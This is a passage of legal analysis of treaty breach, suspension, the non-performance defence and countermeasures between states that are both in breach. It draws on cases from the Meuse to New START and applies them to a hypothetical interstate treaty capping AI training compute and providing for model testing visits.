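A more recent dispute concerns the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and reserves most of the water of the three western ones for Pakistan, though India may build certain hydroelectric plants on them. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. In a letter to Pakistan, India also cited changes in population and energy needs, and accused Pakistan of breaching the treaty by refusing to renegotiate it.

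The Vienna Convention does not use the term "abeyance". Its nearest equivalent is suspension, which needs a recognised ground and normally three months' notice. India's measure took effect immediately. Neither country has ratified the Convention, so India would have to justify the measure under customary law.

The Danube judgment makes that difficult. The Court accepted only a breach of the treaty itself as a ground for termination, and support for terrorism would violate other rules of international law, not a treaty about water. India could try to defend the step as a countermeasure, but it would have to meet the separate conditions for countermeasures. India's complaint about renegotiation does concern the treaty, but the treaty can change only through a new agreement that both states ratify. Pakistan's refusal to accept changes is therefore hard to present as a material breach.

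An arbitral tribunal set up under the treaty was already hearing a case from Pakistan about the design of Indian hydroelectric plants. In June 2025 it ruled unanimously that India's announcement had not deprived it of competence. The treaty does not provide for unilateral abeyance or suspension, and under Article XII it continues until the two governments end it by a ratified treaty. In August the tribunal interpreted the rules for the western rivers and held that India must let their waters flow for Pakistan's use, with limited exceptions. India, which maintains that the tribunal was never validly constituted, took no part in the proceedings and rejected both rulings.

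These decisions support the majority's position in 1997 that one party cannot set a treaty aside on its own authority. They offer A and B less guidance on mutual breach. The June ruling concerned the tribunal's competence and did not decide how international law should classify India's step. The Indus treaty also has an express termination clause, which the treaty between A and B lacks, and is backed by decades of investment in dams and canals. But India's rejection of the rulings suggests a risk for B, which could win the argument that the treaty is still in force and still get neither visits nor chips.

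### Does A's notice end the treaty?

A's position in June resembles Hungary's in May 1992, but differs on some of the points that decided the case.

| Point | Hungary, May 1992 | State A, June |
|---|---|---|
| Had the other side already broken the treaty? | No, the diversion came five months later | Yes, B's run ended in April |
| Had the terminating state broken it earlier? | Yes, by suspending and abandoning its works | Yes, unless a leak by B's testers excused the February refusals |
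| Did that earlier breach cause the other side's? | Yes, according to the Court | B says so, but its run may have begun first |
| How much notice did it give? | Six days | Ten days |

B had completed the oversized run and announced its size, so A can point to a material breach and avoid the objection that its notice was premature.

B will cite paragraph 110 to argue that A's own conduct caused the run. B must show causation, because the International Court of Justice relied on its finding that Czechoslovakia had acted as a result of Hungary's wrongful conduct. Even if the run began before the February refusals, B could argue that the refusals led it to continue past the cap. That might be enough to block A's termination under the majority's approach, but it would not be under Fleischhauer's, because refusing to admit testers did not prevent B from stopping at 10^27 FLOP. A's decision to stop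 all visits and licences in May cannot have caused B's breach, because it came afterwards.

The ten days' notice is a clearer defect. Herczegh thought that Hungary's six days fell within the exception for special urgency, since the new dam was visibly going up. Fleischhauer added that Hungary had protested for six months and warned that the treaty was at risk. A cannot easily claim urgency, because B's run had been over since April. It would need evidence that B was preparing another run, and even then ending the treaty would be a strange remedy, because it would remove the rule that made a second run unlawful. A might argue instead that a treaty of this kind contains an implied right to withdraw, which Article 56 of the Convention sometimes allows, but that article requires twelve months' notice.

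The treaty is therefore most likely still in force when the ten days run out, and A still owes visits and licences unless it has some other excuse. A can try again with a written notice that cites B's run as the ground and allows three months. If B objects, the two must seek a settlement. A's claim would be strong if its February refusals were lawful or had not caused B's breach, and uncertain otherwise.

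A should also consider that ending the treaty would free B to train models of any size, though A could then keep its chips. Fleischhauer pointed out that Hungary would have kept its right to a fair share of the Danube without the treaty, because general international law protects that right. But no general rule limits the computation a state may use to train a model, or obliges it to admit foreign testers. Termination works only for the future, so B would still be responsible for the April run, and A for any visits and licences it had unlawfully withheld.

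## Whether a state in breach can withhold performance or enforce the agreement

If the treaty is still in force, State A needs an excuse for withholding visits and chips, and State B needs one for its April run. Both governments are likely to rely on the old maxim that a party failing to perform its own duties cannot demand performance from the other. A state can cite the maxim to justify withholding what it owes, and if the argument succeeds, the withholding is not a breach. It can also cite the maxim to defeat the other side's claim. If that succeeds, the tribunal will not grant the other side a remedy on the claim, though the state may still be in breach.

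### Withholding one half of an exchange

The non-performance defence (*exceptio non adimpleti contractus*) is the claim that one party need not perform while the other does not. A buyer relies on it when he refuses to pay for goods the seller will not hand over. Hudson explained in *Opinion individuelle de M. Hudson*, from a 1937 case about canals, that neither party to a Roman sale could compel the other to perform unless it had performed, or offered to perform, its own part.

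The defence covers only duties that the parties accepted in return for each other. In the treaty between A and B, each state's duty to admit the other's testers is a natural example. If B refused one of A's four visits, the defence would let A turn away one of B's teams the same day, but A would have to readmit it once B relented. A probably could not suspend the treaty, because one refused visit would be too small a breach to count as material. It could take a countermeasure, but would normally have to call on B to comply first.

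| | Non-performance defence | Suspension for breach | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other state must have done | Failed to perform the duty given in exchange | Committed a material breach | Committed an internationally wrongful act |
| What a state may withhold | Its own half of the exchange | The treaty, in whole or in part | Most duties owed to the wrongdoer, within limits |
| Warning | None, according to states that plead it | Written notice, normally three months | Normally a prior demand |
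| Effect on the duty withheld | Not due until the other side performs | Suspended | Still in force, but excused for a time |

Quickly withholding performance in response to a breach can keep a small dispute small, but the danger is that nobody checks whether the breach happened. Simma (2011), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, notes that in national law a party can always ask a court whether the other side failed to perform. States often have no such court, and a state that wants to leave a treaty for other reasons can use a minor or imagined breach as a pretext. Simma found this so common in practice that he doubted whether the defence had ever become customary law.

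### Two locks on the Meuse

In 1863 Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to supply a group of canals from the river Meuse through a single intake at Maastricht, in Dutch territory. They set the normal quantity at ten cubic metres a second. In 1931 the Netherlands opened a lock at Bosscheveld, just below the intake, and in 1934 Belgium opened one at Neerhaeren. Whenever a boat passed through either lock, river water that had bypassed the intake ran into the same canal. By Dutch figures, the Belgian lock released 3,900 cubic metres each time, or about one cubic metre a second on average.

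In 1936 the Netherlands asked the Permanent Court of International Justice to order an end to the Belgian supply. Belgium replied that the Court could not treat its lock more harshly than the Dutch one. Failing that, it argued that the Netherlands had forfeited the right to invoke the treaty by building works that violated it.

In *The Diversion of Water from the Meuse* (1937), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the complaints that the Netherlands and Belgium had made against each other, by ten votes to three according to *Case Relating to the Diversion of the Water From the Meuse*. The Court held that the Netherlands could change the river's level at Maastricht without Belgian consent, provided this did not harm the arrangements the treaty had set up. Because it found no Dutch breach, the Court did not need to decide whether a state in breach forfeits its treaty rights.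 It did remark that the Netherlands could hardly complain about a lock after setting the example itself.

Dionisio Anzilotti was one of two judges who went further. In a dissent that Simma quotes, he called the maxim "so just, so equitable, so universally recognized" that it must apply between states too. He considered it one of the general principles of law that the Court had to apply under its Statute.

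Manley Hudson agreed with the judgment but asked what would follow if both locks did violate the treaty. He proposed that when two parties have an identical or reciprocal duty, one that is still failing to perform it should not be able to take advantage of a similar failure by the other. On that assumption, the Netherlands was asking the Court to enforce a duty it was breaking every day, so Hudson would have refused the order. He would also have refused a bare declaration that Belgium was in breach, because states tend to respect a declaration as much as an order, and either would have upset the equality between the parties. It made no difference to him that the Dutch lock had opened three years earlier than the Belgian one.

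Hudson wanted courts to apply his rule very sparingly, and he did not think a state had to prove perfect compliance before asking a court to interpret a treaty. He also stressed that the Netherlands was asking for protection against future breaches, not reparation for past ones, which suggests that a claim for past harm might have fared better.

Hudson's opinion is often cited in support of the non-performance defence, but it supports only denying the Netherlands a remedy. He did not say that the Dutch lock made the Belgian one lawful, as the defence would require. Two eminent judges, Hudson and Anzilotti, supported the maxim, but neither wrote for the Court, which did not rule on it.

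### The excuse that the International Law Commission left out

The International Law Commission twice considered including a version of the defence in its articles on state responsibility. In 1984 Willem Riphagen, who was then drafting the articles, proposed that an injured state could suspend duties that corresponded to the breached one or were directly connected with it. The Commission rejected the idea in 1992. In 1999 James Crawford, by then the drafter, proposed a draft article 30 *bis*, which would have excused a state for not complying with a duty if another state's earlier breach of the same or a related duty had directly prevented compliance.

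Crawford's version was much narrower than the maxim because it applied only if the earlier breach had "prevented" compliance. A host state could rely on it if the other side sent no testers, since the host cannot hold a test visit alone. B could not rely on it for the April run, because nothing A did prevented B from halting the run at 10^27 FLOP.

Even this proposal divided the Commission. Simma recounts that one member thought it belonged with *force majeure*, the excuse for events beyond a state's control, while others saw it as a kind of impossibility or a version of clean hands. The Commission dropped the proposal, and its final list has six excuses: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, *force majeure*, distress and necessity.

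The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that the defence is best seen as "a specific feature of certain mutual or synallagmatic obligations", meaning duties that each party accepts in exchange for the other's. A state therefore cannot plead it as a general excuse for any breach. It can still argue that the treaty, properly read, did not yet require it to perform. If a treaty required state A to license chips only in quarters when state B had admitted A's testers, A would owe no licences for a quarter in which B admitted none, and would need no excuse.

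The treaty in the worked case sets out its three duties without linking them. A tribunal would have to infer any link from the treaty's structure and purpose.

### Greece's objection at the NATO summit

The International Court of Justice had a chance to settle the status of the defence in 2011, in a case between Greece and the country now called North Macedonia. Greece objected to its neighbour's use of the name Macedonia. In an Interim Accord of 1995, Greece promised not to oppose North Macedonia's entry into international organisations, provided that it entered as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Greece opposed its admission to NATO at a summit in April 2008 because the two had not settled the name, and North Macedonia sued.

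Greece denied any breach. In case that denial failed, it offered three justifications based on earlier breaches by the other side: the non-performance defence, a response to material breach and a countermeasure. It argued that the non-performance defence was easier to use than the other two because it covered lesser breaches and required neither notice nor prior proof.

Greece's complaints ranged from school textbooks to the renaming of an airport. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 December 2011* (2011) records that the judges accepted only one of them, that the Macedonian army had used a symbol prohibited by the accord. The army stopped using it in 2004, the year of the breach, after Greece protested. The judges did not consider the army's use of the symbol a material breach, and Greece could not show that its objection four years later was a response to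 it. The judges rejected all three of Greece's justifications and found Greece in breach by fifteen votes to one.

Greece had not met even its own conditions for the non-performance defence, so the Court declined to decide whether the defence exists in modern international law. In a declaration published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2011), Judge Mohamed Bennouna objected that the Court had avoided the real issue. He thought it should have determined how far the principle of reciprocity applied among the duties in the accord.

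Simma concluded that the defence is no longer available. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a party can suspend a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention's, and the Convention's rule on breach is Article 60. A state facing a lesser breach can still take countermeasures, because the Convention doesn't affect the law of state responsibility. In a 1970 article, Simma had wanted to keep a small role for the defence in cases of minor breach, but he later changed his mind because he saw no sense in giving states more freedom to respond to minor breaches than to serious ones.

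This argument is strong where the other side has committed a wrong, because a state can then use one of the two remaining routes. But it doesn't cover lawful non-performance, where *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012) argues that the defence may keep an independent, limited role. Suppose an emergency excused A from admitting B's testers for six months. A would have committed no wrong, so B could neither suspend the treaty for breach nor take countermeasures. It would be odd if B still had to admit A's testers during that time.

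Simma's argument also depends on the Convention, which some important states have never joined. The Court has said that Article 60 codifies custom "in many respects", but not that custom contains nothing else, so whether the defence exists is undecided. A government that could justify the same step as a countermeasure would take an unnecessary risk by relying on the defence alone.

### Barring the other side's claim

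States that use the maxim to defeat a claim often cite a sentence from the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, and in 1966 the UN General Assembly declared the mandate over because South Africa had violated it. The Court upheld that decision and said that a party which disowns or does not fulfil its obligations "cannot be recognized as retaining the rights which it claims" under the relationship.

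In context, the sentence explained why the General Assembly could end the mandate after a material breach. The Court was not considering a relationship in which both sides had defaulted, and it did not say that a party loses its rights before anyone has validly ended the relationship. Read alone, the sentence would mean that every state that breaches a treaty immediately loses its rights under it, which would leave the rules on notice and termination with little purpose.

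Clean hands is the contested idea that a party guilty of related wrongdoing cannot bring a claim. The International Law Commission left it out of the articles too, noting that states had raised it mainly to stop courts from hearing cases and that courts had rarely applied it. The International Court of Justice has remained cautious about it. In *Certain Iranian Assets*, Iran sued the United States under a 1955 friendship treaty over American measures that let victims of terrorism collect damages from Iranian state property. The United States replied that Iran had supported terrorism. In 2019 the Court refused to dismiss the case on that ground at the preliminary stage. Sedehi points out in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, however, that the Court left the United States free to raise the argument again on the merits.

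The United States argued that Iran's own misconduct barred its claims, a defence known as clean hands, and lost. In its 2023 judgment, the International Court of Justice said it had never recognised clean hands as customary law or as a general principle. It also found that, even under the American version of the doctrine, Iran's alleged misconduct was not closely enough connected to its claims about property. That leaves some room for the defence when the claimant has broken the treaty it invokes, because the connection would then be much closer.

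### The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal

Iran, Russia and China made that kind of argument in 2025. In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal, lifted earlier UN sanctions and set out how they could return.

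The device for this was snapback, a clause that automatically restores earlier restrictions unless a decision stops it. Under paragraph 11 of the resolution, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed was significant non-performance by another participant. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and if it did not, the old sanctions returned. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but under this clause a permanent member that wanted the old sanctions back could restore them by vetoing the resolution to continue relief. The clause was due to expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025.

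The deal also contained a slower procedure for complaints. A joint commission of the participants had 15 days to settle a complaint, and then their foreign ministers had another 15. An advisory board could then take 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the commission had five days to consider. A participant still dissatisfied after that could go to the Security Council. Together with the Council's 30 days, the sequence could last 80 days. To complete it before the clause expired without shortening any stage, a state would have had to begin by about 30 July.

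### Breaches on both sides

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying at the time. The American sanctions were so broad that they ended nearly all the trade the deal had allowed, according to Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, an interview with Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association.

About a year later Iran began cutting back its own commitments in response. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) rejected this justification because Iran had not exhausted the deal's complaints procedure. They started that procedure against Iran in 2020, but according to Sedehi the joint commission never convened and the later steps did not take place.

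Davenport assessed that by 2025 Iran's violations had brought it to the technical threshold of nuclear weapons. Iran also had a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent by then. In June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its separate inspection agreement. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities later that month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

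Iran, Russia and China alleged that the E3 had breached the deal too, by going along with the American sanctions and adding restrictions of their own. The E3 had promised to take practical measures so that Iran could use the sanctions relief, to protect lawful business and to help trade and finance.

In early August the E3 offered to extend the snapback deadline by six months if Iran resumed negotiations and addressed the most immediate concerns about transparency. On 28 August they notified the Security Council and said they would use the next 30 days to keep talking.

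### Whether the Europeans had lost the right to invoke the clause

Iran, Russia and China made three objections. They accused the E3 of bad faith for pressing on after Iran signed a new cooperation agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. They also argued that the notification was invalid because the E3 had not completed the deal's complaints procedure, which became part of the resolution when the Council annexed the deal to it. Finally, they said that the E3 could not use the enforcement machinery of a deal that the E3 had constantly violated. In their joint letter they quoted the sentence from the Namibia opinion.

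The European case rested on the wording of paragraph 11. The E3 were still participants, they had given notice of what they considered significant non-performance, and the Council had not voted to continue the relief. *Snapback* is a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, and its author had earlier supported using the clause. It adds that Iran, Russia and China had negotiated and accepted the right to invoke the clause, and argues that the E3 were fully entitled to do so, whether or not it was wise.

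The procedural objection is the most serious of the three because the complaints procedure is in the text and the E3 had themselves held Iran to it. They could answer that they had started it in 2020, but the later steps never followed. Paragraph 11 mentions only the notice and the 30 days, so whether the objection succeeds depends on whether that paragraph stands alone or must be read together with the annexed deal.

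The objection about standing is weaker. Paragraph 11 gave the right to participants and did not require them to have complied themselves. Sedehi, who takes the Iranian side's arguments seriously, concedes that the Court has generally not accepted the clean hands doctrine and suggests that reciprocity and good faith would be a better basis for the objection. But if participants lost their rights under the deal by failing to perform, Iran too would have lost its right to sanctions relief.

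An earlier episode supports the European reading. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback to prevent a UN arms embargo on Iran from expiring. According to Just Security, the Security Council's president refused because the United States had left the deal and was no longer a participant, not because it had breached the deal. The E3 had remained in the deal, whether or not they had breached it.

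The parties' obligations also depend on whether the Iran nuclear deal was legally binding. Some lawyers regard it as a political agreement, in which case neither side owed the other treaty performance. Sedehi replies that the participants committed in the preamble to implement it in good faith, which suggests that they meant to be bound. The snapback clause was in the Security Council's own resolution, so the E3 could rely on it even if the deal itself was only political.

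### Sanctions that some states do not recognise

The Security Council failed to adopt a South Korean draft that would have continued the sanctions relief, and then a Russian and Chinese draft that would have allowed more time. The E3 and their allies maintain that the old UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China maintain that the sanctions never returned, and that Resolution 2231 expired three weeks later, permanently ending UN sanctions on Iran.

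The two sides still disagreed in February 2026. The website of the Council's sanctions committee listed the measures as reimposed, and Russia had written to the Secretary-General demanding that he remove the notice. The committee decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from adding names to the sanctions list or acting on violations. They can also stop the Council from reviving the panel of experts that used to investigate violations. States that accept the sanctions can still apply them, but the committee can't act against states that trade with Iran unless Russia and China agree.

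The states that wanted the clause to operate considered that it had, despite the argument that the E3 had lost standing. That argument gave the other states a public reason to ignore the result. The economic effect was limited anyway, because American sanctions had already driven most foreign business out of Iran.

### What A and B could withhold

To use the non-performance defence, each state in the worked case has to identify the duty the other side took on in exchange for the duty that state withheld, and show that the other side was not performing it. The treaty does not say which duties were exchanged for which, so the table uses the most natural pairings.

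| What the state withheld | Duty most likely given in exchange | Was the other state failing to perform it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: two test visits, February | B's duty to admit A's testers | No known refusal by B |
| B: observance of the cap, April | A's duty to observe the cap | No known breach by A |
| A: all remaining visits, May | B's duty to admit A's testers | No known refusal by B |
| A: chip licences, May | Possibly B's duty to observe the cap | Not in May, because the run ended in April |

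On these pairings the defence fails every time, whether or not international law still recognises it.

B could pair the obligations differently, arguing that it accepted the cap only because its testers could monitor A's models, so a refused visit released it from the cap. A tribunal would probably find this strained, because test visits were a poor way to check compliance with the cap. Refusing one of A's teams for each team that A refused would have matched A's breach much more closely.

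B would also have trouble showing that the run was a response, just as Greece failed in 2011 to show that its own conduct was one. B's government did at least call the run a reply in April, whereas Greece's lawyers, in Simma's opinion, thought of their justifications only after the case had begun. But there would still be doubt about when B's run began.

A's best argument in February is that B's testers owed confidentiality in return for being admitted. A would have to establish that unwritten duty and prove the leak. The International Law Commission puts the burden of justifying non-performance on the state that seeks to avoid responsibility, since that state is often the only one that knows the relevant facts. Here, B may be the one that knows them, because A is alleging a leak by B's testers.

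The chip licences are the most plausible item for A to withhold in May, because A may have promised them in exchange for B's restraint. But a party can withhold its half of an exchange only while the other withholds its own, and B's breach ended with the run. If B began another run and passed the cap again, A would have a stronger case for holding back chips. Otherwise A needs to present the May stoppage as a countermeasure aimed at obtaining reparation for the April breach.

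### What A and B could still claim

If both states had accepted the jurisdiction of an international court, B could sue for its chips, and A might reply that a state with an unlawful model has no right to ask for them. After the 2019 ruling in *Certain Iranian Assets*, the court would be unlikely to refuse to hear B's claim. On the merits, A would have a better argument than the United States had in the same case in 2023, because B's misconduct broke the same treaty that B is invoking. But A would still be relying on the clean hands doctrine, which the International Court of Justice has never recognised.

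Hudson's narrower rule would not help A much either. It applies to a claimant that is still failing to perform a similar duty. B's run is over, and exceeding a compute cap is not much like withholding chips. The position would change if the treaty also prohibited keeping or using an oversized model, because B would then be in continuing breach when it asked for an order against A.

A's claim over the April run should survive even if A is still shutting out B's testers, because A's breach concerns a different duty and A is seeking redress for past harm. Under Article 39 of the International Law Commission's articles, a court setting reparation takes account of the injured state's contribution to the injury, so A might receive less if B proved that A's refusals had helped cause the run.

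The 1997 Danube judgment is the best authority for letting both claims proceed. Hungary's earlier breach had prejudiced its right to terminate the treaty, but it did not bar Hungary from claiming compensation. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary and Slovakia each owed the other compensation. A and B can therefore cite the judgment to support their view that a state in breach may still seek redress for the other's breach.

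It is less certain that a court would order future performance. Suppose B had responded to A's refusals by excluding A's testers, and A then asked the court to order B to readmit them. Hudson's rule would fit almost exactly, since both states would be breaking the same duty at the same time. A court that followed him would refuse to order B to admit A's testers while A excluded B's, and would refuse B the same order against A. It could avoid this by ordering both states to resume visits on the same day, provided that each had asked for the other's performance.

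## Countermeasures between two states that are both in breach

Few states could obtain a court order, because an international court can hear a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. A government that can't go to court can still put pressure on the other side by withholding something it owes, which is called a countermeasure. The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures*, a chapter of its articles on state responsibility, sets strict conditions for doing so. A measure that doesn't meet them is another breach, so two governments can both break a treaty while believing they are enforcing it.

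### Before a measure begins

Under Article 49, a state can take a countermeasure only against a state that has injured it through a wrongful act. Mexico argued that a tax that harmed an American company was a countermeasure against American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. Arbitrators rejected this defence in 2008 because the United States was not a party to the case, so they had no power to decide whether it had breached the agreement. If a company from State B brought a similar claim over lost chips, State A's defence could fail for the same reason, even with good evidence about the April run.

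A countermeasure must aim to make the other state stop its breach or repair the harm, not to punish it. A breach that has ended can still justify a countermeasure aimed at reparation. Otherwise a state could avoid countermeasures by finishing its breach quickly. But the International Law Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state that had stopped its breach and paid compensation could still face countermeasures only because it had not given satisfaction, a largely symbolic remedy such as an apology.

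Under Article 52, the injured state must call on the other to comply. If the two have been arguing for months, its earlier letters may be enough. It must also offer to negotiate and announce that it has decided to take countermeasures, although it can do all of this at nearly the same time. This gives the other government a chance to reconsider before the measure takes effect.

A state may take urgent measures without first announcing them or offering talks. It may freeze bank assets, for example, because the other state could otherwise withdraw them almost at once. By its wording, this exception lifts only those requirements, so the state must still make its demand first. State A might use the exception to hold back a shipment of chips about to leave port, but it would be hard to justify stopping every licence for the rest of the year.

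### What a measure may not touch

A countermeasure may affect only the rights of the state that committed the wrong. Other states and companies that lose business as a side effect cannot complain if they had no right to that business. But a countermeasure that also breaks a duty owed to a third state wrongs that state.

This rule makes exceeding a compute cap a poor countermeasure under a treaty with several parties. If State C joined the treaty between A and B, any run by B that exceeded the cap would also breach B's obligation to C, and A's conduct would not excuse that breach. Withholding testing access avoids this problem because a host can refuse one state's testers and still admit another's.

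Article 50 rules out countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, or that violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals or other rules from which no state may depart. A strike on B's data centre therefore cannot be a countermeasure, and the forcible "protective actions" in some draft AI treaties would need a different legal basis. Countermeasures also may not breach the protection of diplomats and their documents. If B's testers had diplomatic status, A could expel them over the alleged leak but could not search them or seize their notes.

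A state taking countermeasures must still follow any procedure for settling the dispute. In a 1972 case between India and Pakistan, the International Court of Justice said that a state could not disable a treaty's jurisdiction clause just by suspending the treaty, because the clause might be there to let a court decide whether the suspension was valid.

An injured state must suspend its countermeasures without undue delay once the wrong has ended and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both states, unless the other side is obstructing the case. The International Law Commission reasoned that the tribunal could order temporary protection instead. B's breach of the cap ended in April, so if both states had accepted a court's jurisdiction, B could bring the dispute there and A would then have to suspend any countermeasures it had based on the run.

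The injured state should also choose, as far as possible, a measure it can reverse. Under Article 53, it must end the measure as soon as the other state has stopped its wrongful act and repaired the harm. The measure must also be proportionate for as long as it lasts.

Some of these conditions have firmer support than others. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice required a countermeasure to respond to a prior wrong, target the state that committed it, follow a demand that the state stop or make reparation, and be proportionate. The court also named reversibility as a condition but did not need to apply it, because the diversion had already failed on proportionality. Its list did not include a separate duty to announce the measure or offer talks. A government that skipped those steps could argue that customary law did not require them, but it would give the other side an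 easy objection.

### Why the order of events matters

A countermeasure that meets every condition is not wrongful towards the state it targets, so that state commits a new breach if it withholds performance in reply. Without this rule, a state that cheated could use the pressure on it to justify cheating more.

Whether each step in a dispute is lawful therefore depends on the step before it. In the worked case, the first step is A's refusals in February, which were lawful only if B's testers had leaked in breach of a duty and A had met the other conditions. The table shows the two states' legal positions in May under each possibility.

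| A's February refusals | B's April run | Who had a wrong to respond to in May? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Unlawful, because B had no wrong to respond to | Only A |
| Unlawful | Lawful countermeasure | Only B |
| Unlawful | Unlawful for another reason, such as its size | Both |

If B denies the leak, the two governments will place themselves in different rows. Each can then sincerely regard its own latest step as enforcement and the other's as a new violation, without accepting the other's view of what happened in February.

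### Replying to an excessive response

In the last row, A committed the first wrong and B's reply went too far. Neither the articles nor their commentary expressly addresses whether A may then take countermeasures against B.

The wording of Article 49 favours A. It allows countermeasures against a state that has committed a wrongful act, which includes an excessive countermeasure, and does not require the injured state to have behaved well. The International Law Commission also says that a wrongdoer does not become a target for "any form or combination of countermeasures", however severe. In the Danube case, Judge Fleischhauer similarly denied that the first state to breach becomes an outlaw, though he was writing about termination.

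A first wrongdoer, however, can usually end the pressure by complying. If it could take countermeasures instead, it could prolong its own breach, and almost every government thinks measures against it are excessive. The Danube judgment also points against A, because the International Court of Justice did not let Hungary rely on a breach it had provoked. That finding also concerned termination rather than countermeasures, so it does not settle the matter.

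The best reading seems to be that a state in breach still has a narrow right to take countermeasures. Suppose A had wrongly refused two visits and B had replied by shutting out A's testers for five years. A could withhold something to make B shorten the ban, but could not use that response to justify its original refusals. A could also avoid the question of whether it has this right by correcting its own breach first. Once A had readmitted B's testers and made up for the lost visits, B would have to end even a lawful countermeasure. If B continued the ban after that, A would be responding to a plain breach.

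The law is also unclear on whether states that suffered no individual injury may take countermeasures. In 1998 several European governments banned Yugoslav flights in response to the crisis in Kosovo. Britain first planned to give the year's notice that its aviation agreement required, but then stopped the flights immediately, saying that President Milosevic had "forfeited the right" to insist on notice because of his human rights record. Yugoslavia called the measures unlawful. The Commission found too few such cases to establish a clear right and left the matter open.

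### Inspections under New START

The closest real dispute over inspection access concerned New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's nuclear bases. The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection and Russia refused it. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia complained about reciprocal access and said the American attempt to restart inspections created "unilateral advantages" for the United States. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie, 2024) links that complaint to American sanctions on Russia. Russia relied on a clause that temporarily exempts certain facilities from inspection. The United States replied that Russia had not identified conditions at any specific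 facility that would justify an exemption.

Russia might have defended its refusal to admit US inspectors as a countermeasure if the United States had been keeping Russian inspectors out. But according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022, and Russia had not announced an inspection since February 2020. Without a request that the United States had refused, Russia would have struggled to prove an earlier US breach.

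The treaty's joint commission was due to discuss inspections in Cairo in November 2022. Russia called off the meeting the day before, and later attributed this partly to the war in Ukraine. It did not reschedule within the 45 days the treaty allowed. The commission was not a court, so it is debatable whether Article 50 protected it as a dispute procedure. But a state that says it is responding to unequal access weakens its case when it refuses to discuss access.

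On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos 2023) reports that, for Russia to resume the treaty, the United States would have to stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks. Neither condition concerned an American breach of New START. Parsie explains that Russian officials relied instead on the rule that lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Two of the treaty's negotiators, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, replied that it had no provision for suspension and that aid to Ukraine did not change what the treaty required.

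The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) later gave another reason, that certain parts of the treaty had been implemented unsatisfactorily. That comes closer to alleging a breach, but to justify a countermeasure, Russia would still have had to show that a specific American act was wrongful and that Russia was seeking compliance. Putin had instead asked for changes in policy elsewhere.

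### The American countermeasures

By June 2023 the United States had announced four countermeasures. Each one corresponded to something that Russia was already withholding.

| What the United States withheld | From | What Russia was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Twice-yearly data on its nuclear forces | 30 March 2023 | Withholding its own data |
| Notices about the location and status of missiles and launchers | 1 June 2023 | Sending none since 28 February |
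| Visas and flight clearances for Russian inspectors | 1 June 2023 | Refusing American inspections since August 2022 |
| Telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during launches | 1 June 2023 | Refusing to meet to agree which launches to cover |

The US State Department said that it had notified Russia in advance and offered to reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance. The United States continued to observe the limits on weapons and, under a separate 1988 agreement, to announce missile launches. It withheld its own data only after confirming that Russia would not send its March data, and in May it published summary figures. These steps closely followed the International Law Commission's conditions for countermeasures.

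The telemetry measure was probably not a countermeasure, although it was called one. The treaty required an exchange only for launches that both sides had agreed on, and the US State Department said the United States had no duty to provide the data unilaterally. Withholding the data therefore broke no obligation and did not need to be justified as a countermeasure.

The measures did not bring Russia back into compliance. Refusing visas put little pressure on a government that had not sent inspectors for three years. A response that copies the other side's breach is easier to defend, but it may withhold something the other side has already chosen to do without.

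Both governments said they were still observing the treaty's limits, but this became harder to check without inspections and data. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The US government's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but said Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of that year. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would respect the limits, but declined to discuss the American concerns.

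### After the treaty expired

New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that President Trump made no formal response. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said it was being "grossly violated".

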